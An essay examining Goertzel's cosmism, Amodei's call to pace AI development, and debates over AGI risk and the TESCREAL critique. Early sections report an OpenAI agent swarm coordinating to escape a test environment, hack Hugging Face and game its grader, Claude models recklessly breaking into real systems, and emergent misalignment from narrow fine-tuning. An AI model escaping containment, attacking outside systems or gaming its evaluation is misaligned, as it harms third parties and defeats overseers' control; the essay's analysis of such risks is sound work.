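In July 2026, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that they exchanged tens of thousands of messages as they coordinated to break out of their test environment and hack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and politicians in several countries called for new rules.

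In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for companies to improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

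Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Model training would continue throughout. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability.

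He also said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their safety then, he argued, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, whereas the systems of 2026 offered researchers a great deal to learn. His argument resembles Goertzel's 2010 proposal to build early systems, learn from them, and then decide whether to go on, pause, or build a guardian. One might therefore have expected Goertzel to agree that it was time to decide.

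Two days later, Goertzel (2026) replied in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, more respectfully than he had replied to Yudkowsky. He granted that developers were proceeding without adequate care and that the risks were real. He also granted that the people now raising the alarm worked on real AI systems and that much of what they said was reasonable, but he thought their sincere worry was "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with a kind of elitism.

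Goertzel explained this with a theory of human nature. In his account, evolution selected individuals for looking after themselves and groups for having members who make sacrifices, so people have both motives and never fully reconcile them. The two were mostly compatible in small bands but often conflict in a civilisation of strangers, and people hide the conflict from themselves by telling stories in which they are more consistent than they are. An executive can therefore believe in a danger and profit from a remedy without noticing that the profit influences the belief. Goertzel regards evil as a loss of balance that can happen to any person, company or country, and said it had happened to him more than once.

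The theory applies to everybody, so we can't use it to decide which of two interested parties is right. Goertzel has a rival AGI project and a token whose holders would suffer if governments restricted AGI, so by his own reasoning we should expect a flattering story from him too. Whether a slowdown would reduce the danger depends on what the slowdown does, whatever either side's motives are.

There is still good evidence of self-interest in the call for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei wrote that coordination would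 give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". However, Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of rival companies had joined the call. A firm that is behind gains little from freezing the companies' relative positions. Clark, himself a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that more than 1,300 employees had asked the American government to help them pace AI progress.

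Karpf shares Goertzel's suspicion but argues that if the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, outsiders should regulate it. He also denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. Goertzel treats the arrival of AGI as settled and sees regulation mainly as a way for a few companies to keep others out. Someone could accept everything Goertzel says about Amodei's motives and still agree with Karpf.

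### Whether anyone could enforce a slowdown

Goertzel makes his better argument against slowing down in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*. He wrote it before Amodei's essay, in answer to an earlier proposal from Anthropic. The company wanted the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" and to prepare ways for laboratories in different countries to check that the others had stopped. It compared this with nuclear missile treaties, but admitted that those had taken decades and that there was not that much time.

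Goertzel answered that checking is possible only if AGI needs enormous data centres, which inspectors can find and watch, and not if it can run on scattered ordinary machines. He added that AI, unlike nuclear missiles, makes a country richer, so a rich country would be asking poorer ones to give up growth as well as weapons. He also criticised OpenAI, which wanted the United States to stay ahead and favour defensive uses, arguing that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, can train its defensive habits away.

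The point about data centres matters most. Goertzel is trying to build an AGI that runs on ordinary hardware, and he writes that if he succeeds, the dependence on giant facilities will rapidly disappear. He has not succeeded yet, and the systems that frightened Amodei came from companies with vast computing resources, so for now inspectors would have large data centres to inspect. His argument shows that a slowdown may become unenforceable later, partly through his own efforts. For someone who wants a slowdown, that is a reason to act soon and to regard Hyperon as part of the problem.

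He acknowledged weak points in his own plan. The most serious is that a small group might need only a brief advantage in one field, such as engineered viruses, to kill most of humanity, and a network of defenders could not recall a virus after its release. He also doubted that secrecy would prevent this. He repeated that he was an optimist and saw no reason to think catastrophe "especially probable", but said that any chance meaningfully above zero deserved hard thought.

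Events since September bear on Goertzel's prediction that the slowdown would come to nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the industry. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and pace the most advanced systems. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. Goertzel shares this view of a pause, but not for that reason. Evaluators are now at work, but they can observe a company's speed without reducing it, so Goertzel may still prove right on the most important point, that development will not slow.

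Pessimists criticised Amodei from the opposite side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same complaint would apply to much of Goertzel's optimism.

### His claims and the AI of 2025 and 2026

Goertzel expected people to see AGI coming, and he has been largely right, since companies have released a long series of steadily more capable models that anyone could examine. But the steps have become large. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 per cent. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent. This was slower than a sudden leap to superintelligence, but six months is only about as long as a legislature takes to hold hearings. Gradual progress towards human-level AI is also weak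 evidence of the pace afterwards, which Goertzel himself now expects to be very fast.

Goertzel was also right that training shapes how language models behave, and he takes this as a hint that machines can learn values. But the same evidence fits poorly with his claim that values and intelligence go together. If engineers can change a model's values while its abilities stay roughly the same, the two are separable in practice, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

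In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. When asked about other subjects, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the examples requested insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. So a small amount of narrow training can make a capable model behave badly, and its intelligence doesn't prevent this. But the result favours Goertzel in one respect, because the bad traits appeared together, as if the model had taken on a character. This fits his view that values are part of the whole mind better than it fits the view that a goal is a separate part added from outside. Good traits may spread in the same way. Nobody knows whether either pattern would hold in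 a superintelligence that rewrites itself.

The incidents of 2026 involved stronger systems. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had seen milder versions of the OpenAI episode. In September the company published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

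As far as Anthropic could tell, these models were not trying to hurt anyone, and people had misinformed them about where they were, so the cases are poor evidence for a treacherous turn. They are better evidence for a more ordinary danger, central to the argument Goertzel rejects, that a system will harm people because they happen to be in the way of its task. Engineers had trained these models to be careful, but the training was not enough in an unfamiliar situation. A superintelligence would meet many unfamiliar situations, and people would have less chance to correct it after the first.

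Goertzel also hoped that superintelligences would cooperate. He told Shapira that they would probably form a well-coordinated "mindplex", something between a mind and a society, because cooperating agents can solve more problems than competing ones. The agents in the OpenAI swarm cooperated very well, but they did so against outsiders, as armies do. Efficient cooperation within a group therefore doesn't assure that the group will treat outsiders well.

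His own agents also misbehave, on a smaller scale. His team has built OmegaClaw, which combines a language model with Hyperon's symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while talking to people. Goertzel said in the debate that it sometimes misunderstands what its users want and does "the wrong dumb thing", and that it has disabled itself by changing its own code. His team now has it test changes on a copy first. He regards these failures as useful lessons from a system too weak to be dangerous, and he is probably right. But he also said that OmegaClaw became interesting because it is on the internet and not in a sealed box, and a stronger system with the same access would be harder to learn from safely.

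Goertzel's remaining forecast is that scaled-up language models will not become AGI. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, published its report in response on 10 September. The society noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted one. Researchers have proposed many tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, earning a degree, or doing ordinary jobs. The AI researcher Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten difficult tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

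Measured this way, Astra is impressive but uneven. It scored 57.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody had tried it on several of the other proposed tests. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to the company, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society pointed out that several systems together may achieve something that none of them could achieve alone.

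A few months earlier Goertzel had told Shapira that language models were "derivative" and shallowly recombined their training data. That claim is very hard to maintain, at least for mathematics, now that Astra has scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath problems. He can still say that the leading systems are no longer plain language models, because they work with external memory, proof checkers and other tools. He had argued that a language model would need such additions, though he doubted that adding them would be enough. He also thinks a true AGI must keep learning from experience, as a brain does, whereas companies train a model and then freeze it. Astra's scores don't show whether AGI requires this kind of learning or whether it is only one way of getting there.

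Some researchers with no attachment to Goertzel's designs also doubt that AGI is imminent. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) called the claims of a coming AGI apocalypse spurious and considered the reckless building of ever larger AI systems the bigger threat. They and Goertzel may be right about what counts as AGI, but the forecast is less reassuring than it was in 2023. If it is wrong, the first AGI will come from the kind of system that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about, made by companies that Goertzel doesn't trust. People may have somewhat longer to prepare if it is right, though by Goertzel's own account an AI could kill everyone without reaching human level.

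## Why explicit cosmists tend to reject AI-risk arguments, and which ones do not

Goertzel thinks AGI could kill everyone, but he would still double the speed of everybody's research. Giulio Prisco, who wrote most of the ten convictions that open Goertzel's manifesto, holds a similar view. Very few people call themselves cosmists, and another of them is not at all relaxed about extinction, so these two cases are weak evidence that cosmism makes people relaxed about it.

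### Who counts as a cosmist

Goertzel and Prisco clearly count as explicit cosmists. In an interview printed in Prisco and Kazlev (2024), *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, Prisco says that others regard him, along with Goertzel, as a main exponent of "neo-cosmist thought". De Garis also calls himself a Cosmist, but he uses the word for someone who wants to build artilects even if doing so causes terrible harm.

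Alexey Turchin, the Russian researcher who looked for a safer overseer than Goertzel's AI Nanny, is a doubtful example of an explicit cosmist. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Alexei Turchin* describes him as a transhumanist who draws on Fedorov and exemplifies a "cosmist conviction" about the redeeming power of intelligence. That phrase is the association's, and one can safely say only that he continues a project of Russian cosmism. Cosmists apply the label freely. Goertzel dedicated his manifesto to another Turchin, the computer scientist Valentin Turchin, and wrote that he had rarely met anyone more cosmist, although the two had never explicitly discussed cosmism.

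That leaves three self-described cosmists who have written much about the danger: Goertzel, Prisco and de Garis. All three accept that AGI could end the human race. Goertzel and Prisco deny that it probably will, and de Garis gives no probability. None of them has called for an immediate halt.

Three people are too few to support a general rule. If half of all futurists opposed a halt, three chosen at random would all oppose it one time in eight. These three were not chosen at random either, since de Garis is an old friend of Goertzel's and Prisco says he agrees with everything in Goertzel's book. Prisco has also called Mormon transhumanism and Terasem, a new religious movement, "essentially Cosmist", and their members may think differently about AI. In Russia, the tradition can even support opposition to transhumanism. The full title of The Conversation's *Russian cosmism* calls it "a national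 mythology against transhumanism".

### Prisco's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

Prisco trained as a physicist, worked in aerospace, and now heads the Italian Transhumanist Association. A week after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, he reviewed it in Mindplex under the title *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025). Despite the title, he concedes that a machine might eat the Earth, and he agrees that nobody can solve the alignment problem, because nobody can impose their wishes on beings much smarter than themselves.

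He nevertheless expects things to go well, because he thinks a real superintelligence would have a wider range of values than ours, which could include compassion towards other sentient beings. "It will not be a thing, but a person," he writes. A wide range of values is a reason to doubt that it would care only about paperclips, but a weaker reason to expect it to be kind. A mind can care about many things without caring about us, just as most people have a wide range of values and would still destroy a wasps' nest in the attic.

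Prisco compares the risk to that of going outdoors when there might be a random shooter. He says he could be killed tomorrow, but he won't stay at home. He anticipates the objection that a shooter kills one person while a superintelligence kills everyone, and answers that one person with a synthetic plague could kill everyone too. That may be true, but a second danger doesn't make the first one small. People go outdoors because the chance of being shot is tiny, and the dispute is about whether the chance of extinction is also tiny.

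He also argues that a ban would fail, because one very smart person might make a breakthrough with a single graphics processor, and if governments outlaw AI, only outlaws will have it. But he would oppose a moratorium even if governments could enforce it, because he regards creating our successors as humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty". In a comment under Goertzel's reply to the same book, he is a little less fatalistic about how these successors will turn out. He says good parenting helps, though a well-raised AGI might still become a psychopath, as a human child might.

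Prisco isn't indifferent to catastrophe in general. Danaylov (2012) listed him in *Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church* as an adviser to the Lifeboat Foundation, which works to protect humanity from existential risks.

### Turchin and the resurrection of the dead

Turchin shares Prisco's hope of bringing back the dead, but he has spent much of his career trying to prevent extinction. Arch Mission Foundation's *Alexey Turchin* says that he has worked since 2010 at a Moscow foundation for life extension and started a company that collects data about people so that someone can later bring them back to life.

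Turchin's 2019 talk *You only live twice* treated death as a loss of information. He proposed that a superintelligent AI could run a detailed simulation of all human history, based on DNA samples, written records, archaeological finds and memories. If the simulation were accurate enough, it would contain everyone who ever lived, and the AI could move each of them to an afterlife matching their expectations. He also considered whether the simulated people would suffer unnecessarily and whether they could have consented.

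His work on risk is more practical. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, complained that people had many ideas for preventing catastrophe but no way to decide which to try first. He suggested sorting them into a Plan A and a fallback Plan B. He plans for his own immortality the same way, with defeating ageing as Plan A and cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, as Plan B. In his newsletter on Russia and existential risk, carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, he warned that a country with advanced technology, poor management and a high tolerance of risk might contribute to a global disaster. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* (2021) introduced him as planning to outsmart a future AI.

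Fedorov's project fits well with this caution, because somebody has to survive to carry it out. It also weakens Goertzel's claim that delaying AGI kills his grandmother. If a later civilisation can bring her back, she would lose only some time to a delay, whereas extinction might leave nobody to revive her. On this reasoning, believers in technological resurrection ought to be unusually patient. They could avoid this conclusion by supposing that the machines that replace us will revive the dead. Turchin has some grounds for that hope, since he thinks benevolent superintelligences far outnumber malevolent ones across the universe, but he still works on AI risk. Prisco, who believes in resurrection at least as strongly, wants to move quickly.

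### People who reach similar conclusions without cosmism

Several people outside the movement help to show what cosmism adds. None of them describes himself as a cosmist.

Shane Legg, Goertzel's former employee at Webmind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked about extinction soon after human-level AI, he said the chance might be 5 per cent or 50, and that nobody had a good estimate. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He takes the danger much more seriously than Goertzel does, but like Goertzel he has kept building AI. In 2008 he told Yudkowsky that trying to solve Friendly AI completely before building anything powerful would be a risky strategy in practice.

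The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the phrase "mind children", which both Goertzel and Prisco use. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, places him with Kurzweil among the dreamers of a "fantastic paradise" in which robots improve mankind. Moravec also expected the robots to displace mankind, and thought we should help them and then bow out. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a similar case in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession". Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that another writer calls such people the "cheerful apocalyptics". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes a September 2025 symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor". A former congressman told the audience that AI could be just a tool for human flourishing, and the organiser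 replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

The effective accelerationists (e/acc) want to develop AI as fast as possible. Two pseudonymous writers started the movement, one of whom was later identified as Guillaume Verdon, a quantum-computing researcher with an AI hardware company. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote its best-known manifesto, which equated slowing AI with murder, a harsher version of Goertzel's remark about his grandmother. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* notes that Andreessen agrees with safety researchers that AGI is possible but expects it to bring abundance. Prisco supports the movement. Goertzel told Shapira that he was closer to "d/acc", which favours decentralized and defensive technology, and that he had reservations about acceleration.

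Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, say nothing about the cosmos. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory with parables. Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but also gave them a taste for ice cream. The founders reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas engineers adjust every parameter of a neural network directly. They conclude that training is more like a human upbringing, since someone who grows up where everybody thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

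They also say that the behaviors the book cites as evidence of alien drives in AIs, such as cheating on programming tasks, flattery and a chatbot's antisemitic outburst, are distinctly human. They deny that people will get only one try. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they argue that AIs will pass through a similar stage in which engineers can still find and fix faults.

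The point about the genome is good and makes the evolutionary analogy much less frightening. The point about human drives is less comforting. A commenter replied that any one human who became superintelligent would also pose a high risk of disaster, because that person's wishes would differ from everyone else's. Barnett and colleagues say that when a coworker brings cookies to the office, nobody suspects poison without specific evidence. But we have long experience of coworkers and cookies, and none of superintelligence. Another commenter thought it silly to answer a logical argument about future machines by pointing to a lack of present evidence. That goes too far, because a theory about how training works should also have implications for the models engineers have already trained.

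One can reject the case for doom on ordinary technical grounds, without relying on cosmism. Mechanize's founders do so, as does the veteran AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan in an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026).

### A universe that favours mind

Goertzel and Prisco give most of the explanations below as their own reasons. One is their belief that the universe favors intelligence. If this belief explained why cosmists reject AI-risk arguments, people who hold it would be calm about AGI and people who don't would be worried.

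It fits Prisco best. In *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 13* (2024), he writes of a "cosmic operating system", which he also calls God, that can pursue its goals through natural processes or advanced civilisations. He told Goertzel's readers that the universe would provide for both us and our mind children.

The accelerationists have a version without God. A closed system drifts towards disorder, or entropy. A living thing keeps itself orderly by taking in usable energy and giving off waste heat, which increases the disorder around it. According to some physicists, such pockets of order form because they help the whole system run down faster. Prisco imagines a room that gets untidy slowly by itself and quickly once the universe puts a teenager in it. The accelerationists conclude that we go along with the "will of the universe" by building ever larger and more orderly systems, such as a technological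 economy run by superintelligences.

Even if the physics is right, it offers humans no protection. A machine that covered the Earth with computers would presumably produce waste heat faster than the forests and cities it replaced, so that outcome would fit the physics too. Prisco recognizes this problem. He disagrees with the philosopher Nick Land, who inspired some of the movement's ideas, because the force that drives history in Land's account is indifferent to human suffering. Prisco argues that the universe can't be completely indifferent to us because we are part of it, but the dodo was also part of the universe and still went extinct.

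Treating this as a duty raises another difficulty. In Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* (2025), Prisco agrees with David Hume that one can't derive what ought to be from what is, and says he distrusts attempts to derive morality from science. A year earlier, he had accepted that full-speed AI must be right because it reflects the will of the universe. He can reconcile the two positions if he means God's will rather than thermodynamics, but then the argument will persuade only people who share his religion. And if the spread of mind is inevitable, a ten-year delay should hardly matter.

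De Garis also fits the pattern, since he expects no help from the cosmos and is afraid. Turchin doesn't fit, because he expects most superintelligences to be benevolent and still prepares for a bad one. Goertzel fits only partly. He told Shapira that a superintelligence might notice a field of other minds that we have been too dumb to see, which would change the whole question of rogue machines. But he called this speculation, and he doesn't base his argument on it.

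### Successors who matter as much as we do

A person who values artificial minds as much as human ones has less to fear from replacement. This would explain why de Garis, Moravec and Sutton oppose a halt without being optimistic about human survival. Prisco includes our successors in what he calls his "circle of compassion" and thinks of them as grandchildren. He also expects them to take us along, perhaps as minds copied into their own, and agrees that people like him shouldn't suddenly die out.

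Yudkowsky complicates this pattern. Mindplex quotes him declaring in the 1990s that reaching the Singularity as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He has since changed his mind about the speed, but much less about the goal. In a footnote to their book, he and Soares say that life from Earth, including superhuman artificial minds, should eventually fill the stars "with fun and wonder". They also reject the idea that giving way to something smarter would at least be a meaningful death for humanity.

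Both sides can value artificial minds and still disagree about whether the ones we are likely to build would be worth having. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that machines replace us, and that this would be a disaster only if the machines didn't lead worthwhile lives. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that their lives would be worthwhile sees a 5 per cent chance of disaster (0.5 × 0.1), while someone who thinks this only 1 per cent likely sees a 49.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.99). Even a person who doesn't mind human extinction therefore needs to know something about what training produces. The organisers of the New York symposium seem to recognise this, since they want a *worthy* successor, and anyone who seriously wants one has a reason to go slowly.

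### Minds that grow and live among others

Goertzel's main objection to the pessimists is that they model minds as optimizers. He prefers the idea of open-ended intelligence, in which a mind is driven both to keep existing and to grow into something new, and these drives both conflict with and support each other. If this difference explains the dispute, we would expect people to fear AI if they think of minds as optimizers, but not if they think of them as growing and social.

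Legg makes a good test, because he and Marcus Hutter wrote the best-known definition of intelligence as goal achievement. They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. A 10-bit environment has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. The environment supplies the reward, and an agent gets as much credit for a cruel task as for a kind one. Anyone who thinks of intelligence this way will find the orthogonality thesis almost obvious. Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis is "dishonest", because goals are interwoven with the rest of a mind. Legg and Goertzel worked together on the same kind of project, and their views of the risk differ in the direction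 their theories would suggest.

Other cases don't fit this pattern. De Garis also expects engineers to grow minds rather than design them, but this frightens him. Sutton has spent his career on machines that maximise reward, yet he looks forward to their taking over. Barnett and colleagues share Goertzel's faith in upbringing but derive it from the mathematics of training. The theory explains Goertzel's own arguments well, but it doesn't reliably predict who will be afraid of AI.

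### Fear of concentrated power

Goertzel told Shapira that when the web appeared, he became "possessed" with the idea of an AI spread over machines around the world with no central owner. He was something of an anarcho-socialist then and found the libertarians on the Extropians list annoying, though he hired one of them. He now asks whether we should be more afraid of many groups each pursuing their own ends with human-level AGI, or of Trump, Xi and Putin each controlling a large AGI.

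Prisco's distrust is broader. Whenever somebody proposes a ban, he asks who "the authorities" are. He told his interviewer that politicians and the media want people to be afraid of AI "just to control us better and steal more money from us". He offers no evidence for this claim, and it would not explain why Legg is worried.

People who think this way should oppose any halt run by a government or a few companies, whatever they believe about the odds of extinction. Self-described cosmists share this position more than they share any belief about the universe, but it isn't specific to cosmism. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Duncan (2026) dismisses rogue superintelligence and warns that a handful of companies are using the fear of it to lock everyone else out.

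But fear of tyranny can also be a reason to delay AGI. If the likely owners of the first AGI are three rulers whom Goertzel distrusts, one could reasonably want nobody to have it for a while. He rejects a halt partly because he thinks it would not last, and partly because he expects to build AGI first. If he did not expect to be first, his politics would give him much less reason to hurry.

### Interests and self-selection

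Critics tend to attribute Goertzel's views to his personal stake in AGI, since he has spent his life working on it and has a token to sell. He would not give these as his reasons. If the critics are right, we would expect people who build AGI to be more likely to dismiss the danger than people who don't.

Money is only part of the explanation. In a summary of a 2026 podcast interview, Qureshi reports the guest's view that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, while people gain status by promising to replace all human labour, as Mechanize does. Self-selection can also leave the field mostly unworried, even without incentives of money or status. For example, half of a group of 100 people interested in AGI might think it will probably kill everyone. If four in five of the worried people refuse to build it, and one in five of the others loses interest, ten worried builders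 and forty unworried ones remain. The field is then 80 per cent unworried, although nobody has changed their mind.

This probably explains a good deal about AGI conferences, but it explains individual cases poorly. Prisco doesn't build AGI and is as confident as Goertzel. De Garis built artificial brains and had nightmares about them. Legg co-founded one of the world's most successful AI laboratories while calling AI the century's greatest risk. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that the signatories of the 2023 statement included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Hinton once suggested a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent.

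Even if Goertzel's views perfectly fit his interests as an AGI developer, that would not show they are wrong. Those interests are a reason to check his forecasts against other evidence and to give less weight to claims he doesn't support. They matter most where he offers only an intuition, such as his belief that he will reach AGI before the big companies.

### The same test for those who warn

People who warn of extinction have interests as well. Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* estimated the funding for AI pessimism at $883 million over ten years, and later at about $1.5 billion. The institute argues for a different philosophy of AI, and its total covers far more than research on extinction. Still, a person whose salary comes from that money would find it awkward to conclude that AI is safe. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses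 technology's "prophets" of claiming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can protect us from it. That accusation fits the head of an AI company better than it fits Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky didn't start out with that interest. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done. He had wanted to build the AI himself, and he gave up that ambition because of this conclusion. The conclusion later brought him a different career and many admirers. His side is now self-selected too, since people who find the argument weak seldom apply for jobs at MIRI.

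The counterpart of Prisco's belief in a friendly universe is the long tradition of predicting the end of the world. Thelot places AI pessimists in that tradition, citing a list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, most of them religious. The list is a fair reason to be wary of anyone who feels certain that the end is coming. But it is weaker evidence about the odds of extinction than it seems, because nobody would have survived to add a correct prediction to it.

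## Whether cosmism belongs with existential-risk thought, the dispute since 2023

Goertzel and Yudkowsky have disagreed for about twenty-five years over whether people should be building AGI. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres see this as a dispute within a group of related movements. Their acronym TESCREAL covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that self-improving AI will bring about the Singularity), cosmism, rationalism (the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason), effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time) and longtermism (the view that our effects on the far future matter enormously). They argue that these movements form a single bundle, and that it is one of the main reasons companies are racing to build AGI.

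### The case for the bundle

Gebru is known for her work on bias in algorithms, and Torres spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Torres explained the acronym in June 2023 in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, part of a series on eugenics that Torres was curating for Truthdig, a left-leaning American site. The academic paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", followed in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday, a journal about the internet.

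Gebru and Torres first say, in the paper's abstract (reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society), that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Engineers can test a translation program by comparing its output with the work of good translators, but no list of tasks would cover a machine meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres argue that many people still treat building one as an obvious goal because of values that come largely from Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve the human race by controlling who has children.

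They trace each movement to the one before it. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The Extropians were the first organised group of modern transhumanists, formed in 1988, and Yudkowsky was one of them before he founded LessWrong. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online digest of the paper, also lists signs that eugenic attitudes survived. For example, Bostrom once counted the possibility that less intelligent people would outbreed the rest as an existential risk.

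The same people also appear in several of these movements. Torres says the acronym began as a way to avoid repetition, because describing Bostrom meant saying that he was a transhumanist, had been an Extropian, expected the Singularity, had helped found longtermism, and was close to both the rationalists and the effective altruists.

The last reason is a shared vision of the future in which people re-engineer themselves, become immortal, settle the universe and fill it with trillions of posthuman minds. In this vision, superintelligent AGI is the most direct way to get there. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google also want profit, but considers the vision no less important.

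### Where Goertzel comes in

Gebru and Torres take their account of modern cosmism from Goertzel's manifesto. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres called cosmism "transhumanism on steroids", because cosmists want to remake the universe as well as themselves. Globaia dates the movement from 2010 and lists Goertzel as its only figure.

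The passages Torres quotes from the manifesto come from its ten convictions, most of which Prisco wrote. Torres's summary omits Goertzel's three values of joy, growth and choice, and his statement that cosmists should not force anyone to become posthuman. A reader would learn what cosmists hope to build but not that Goertzel wants people to be free to refuse it. The omission is unfair to him, but not hugely so, because his principles offer little protection to people who refuse.

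Goertzel also matters to Gebru and Torres because he co-edited the first book on AGI and popularised the term. Gebru says that reading him convinced her of a direct link between eugenics and the drive to build AGI, since he wanted AGI in order to create beings that aren't human at all. She is right about his aim, but someone who builds an artificial mind doesn't decide which humans should have children, as eugenicists did, or sterilise people against their will, as they did in California until 1979. Eugenics and AGI development could share the habit of ranking beings by intelligence, but that charge fits de Garis, who values one artilect at a trillion trillion humans, much better than it fits Goertzel.

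Gebru also said she hadn't known what cosmism was until she began work on the paper. She had heard of Goertzel, but he "wasn't super influential" in her part of AI. If a prominent AI researcher could work for years without encountering cosmism, it is unlikely to be a major cause of what her field does, though an idea can influence people who have never heard its name. The strongest link between Goertzel and the present race is Shane Legg, who went from Webmind to DeepMind. But Legg doesn't call himself a cosmist, and DeepMind started in the year the manifesto came out, so the book can hardly have inspired it.

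### Doomers and accelerationists

One objection to the bundle is that it includes both people who want to ban AGI and people who want it as soon as possible. Torres answers that these "doomers" and "accelerationists" both want a digital, spacefaring, more or less immortal civilisation, and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres as calling the futures imagined by effective accelerationists and effective altruists "more or less identical".

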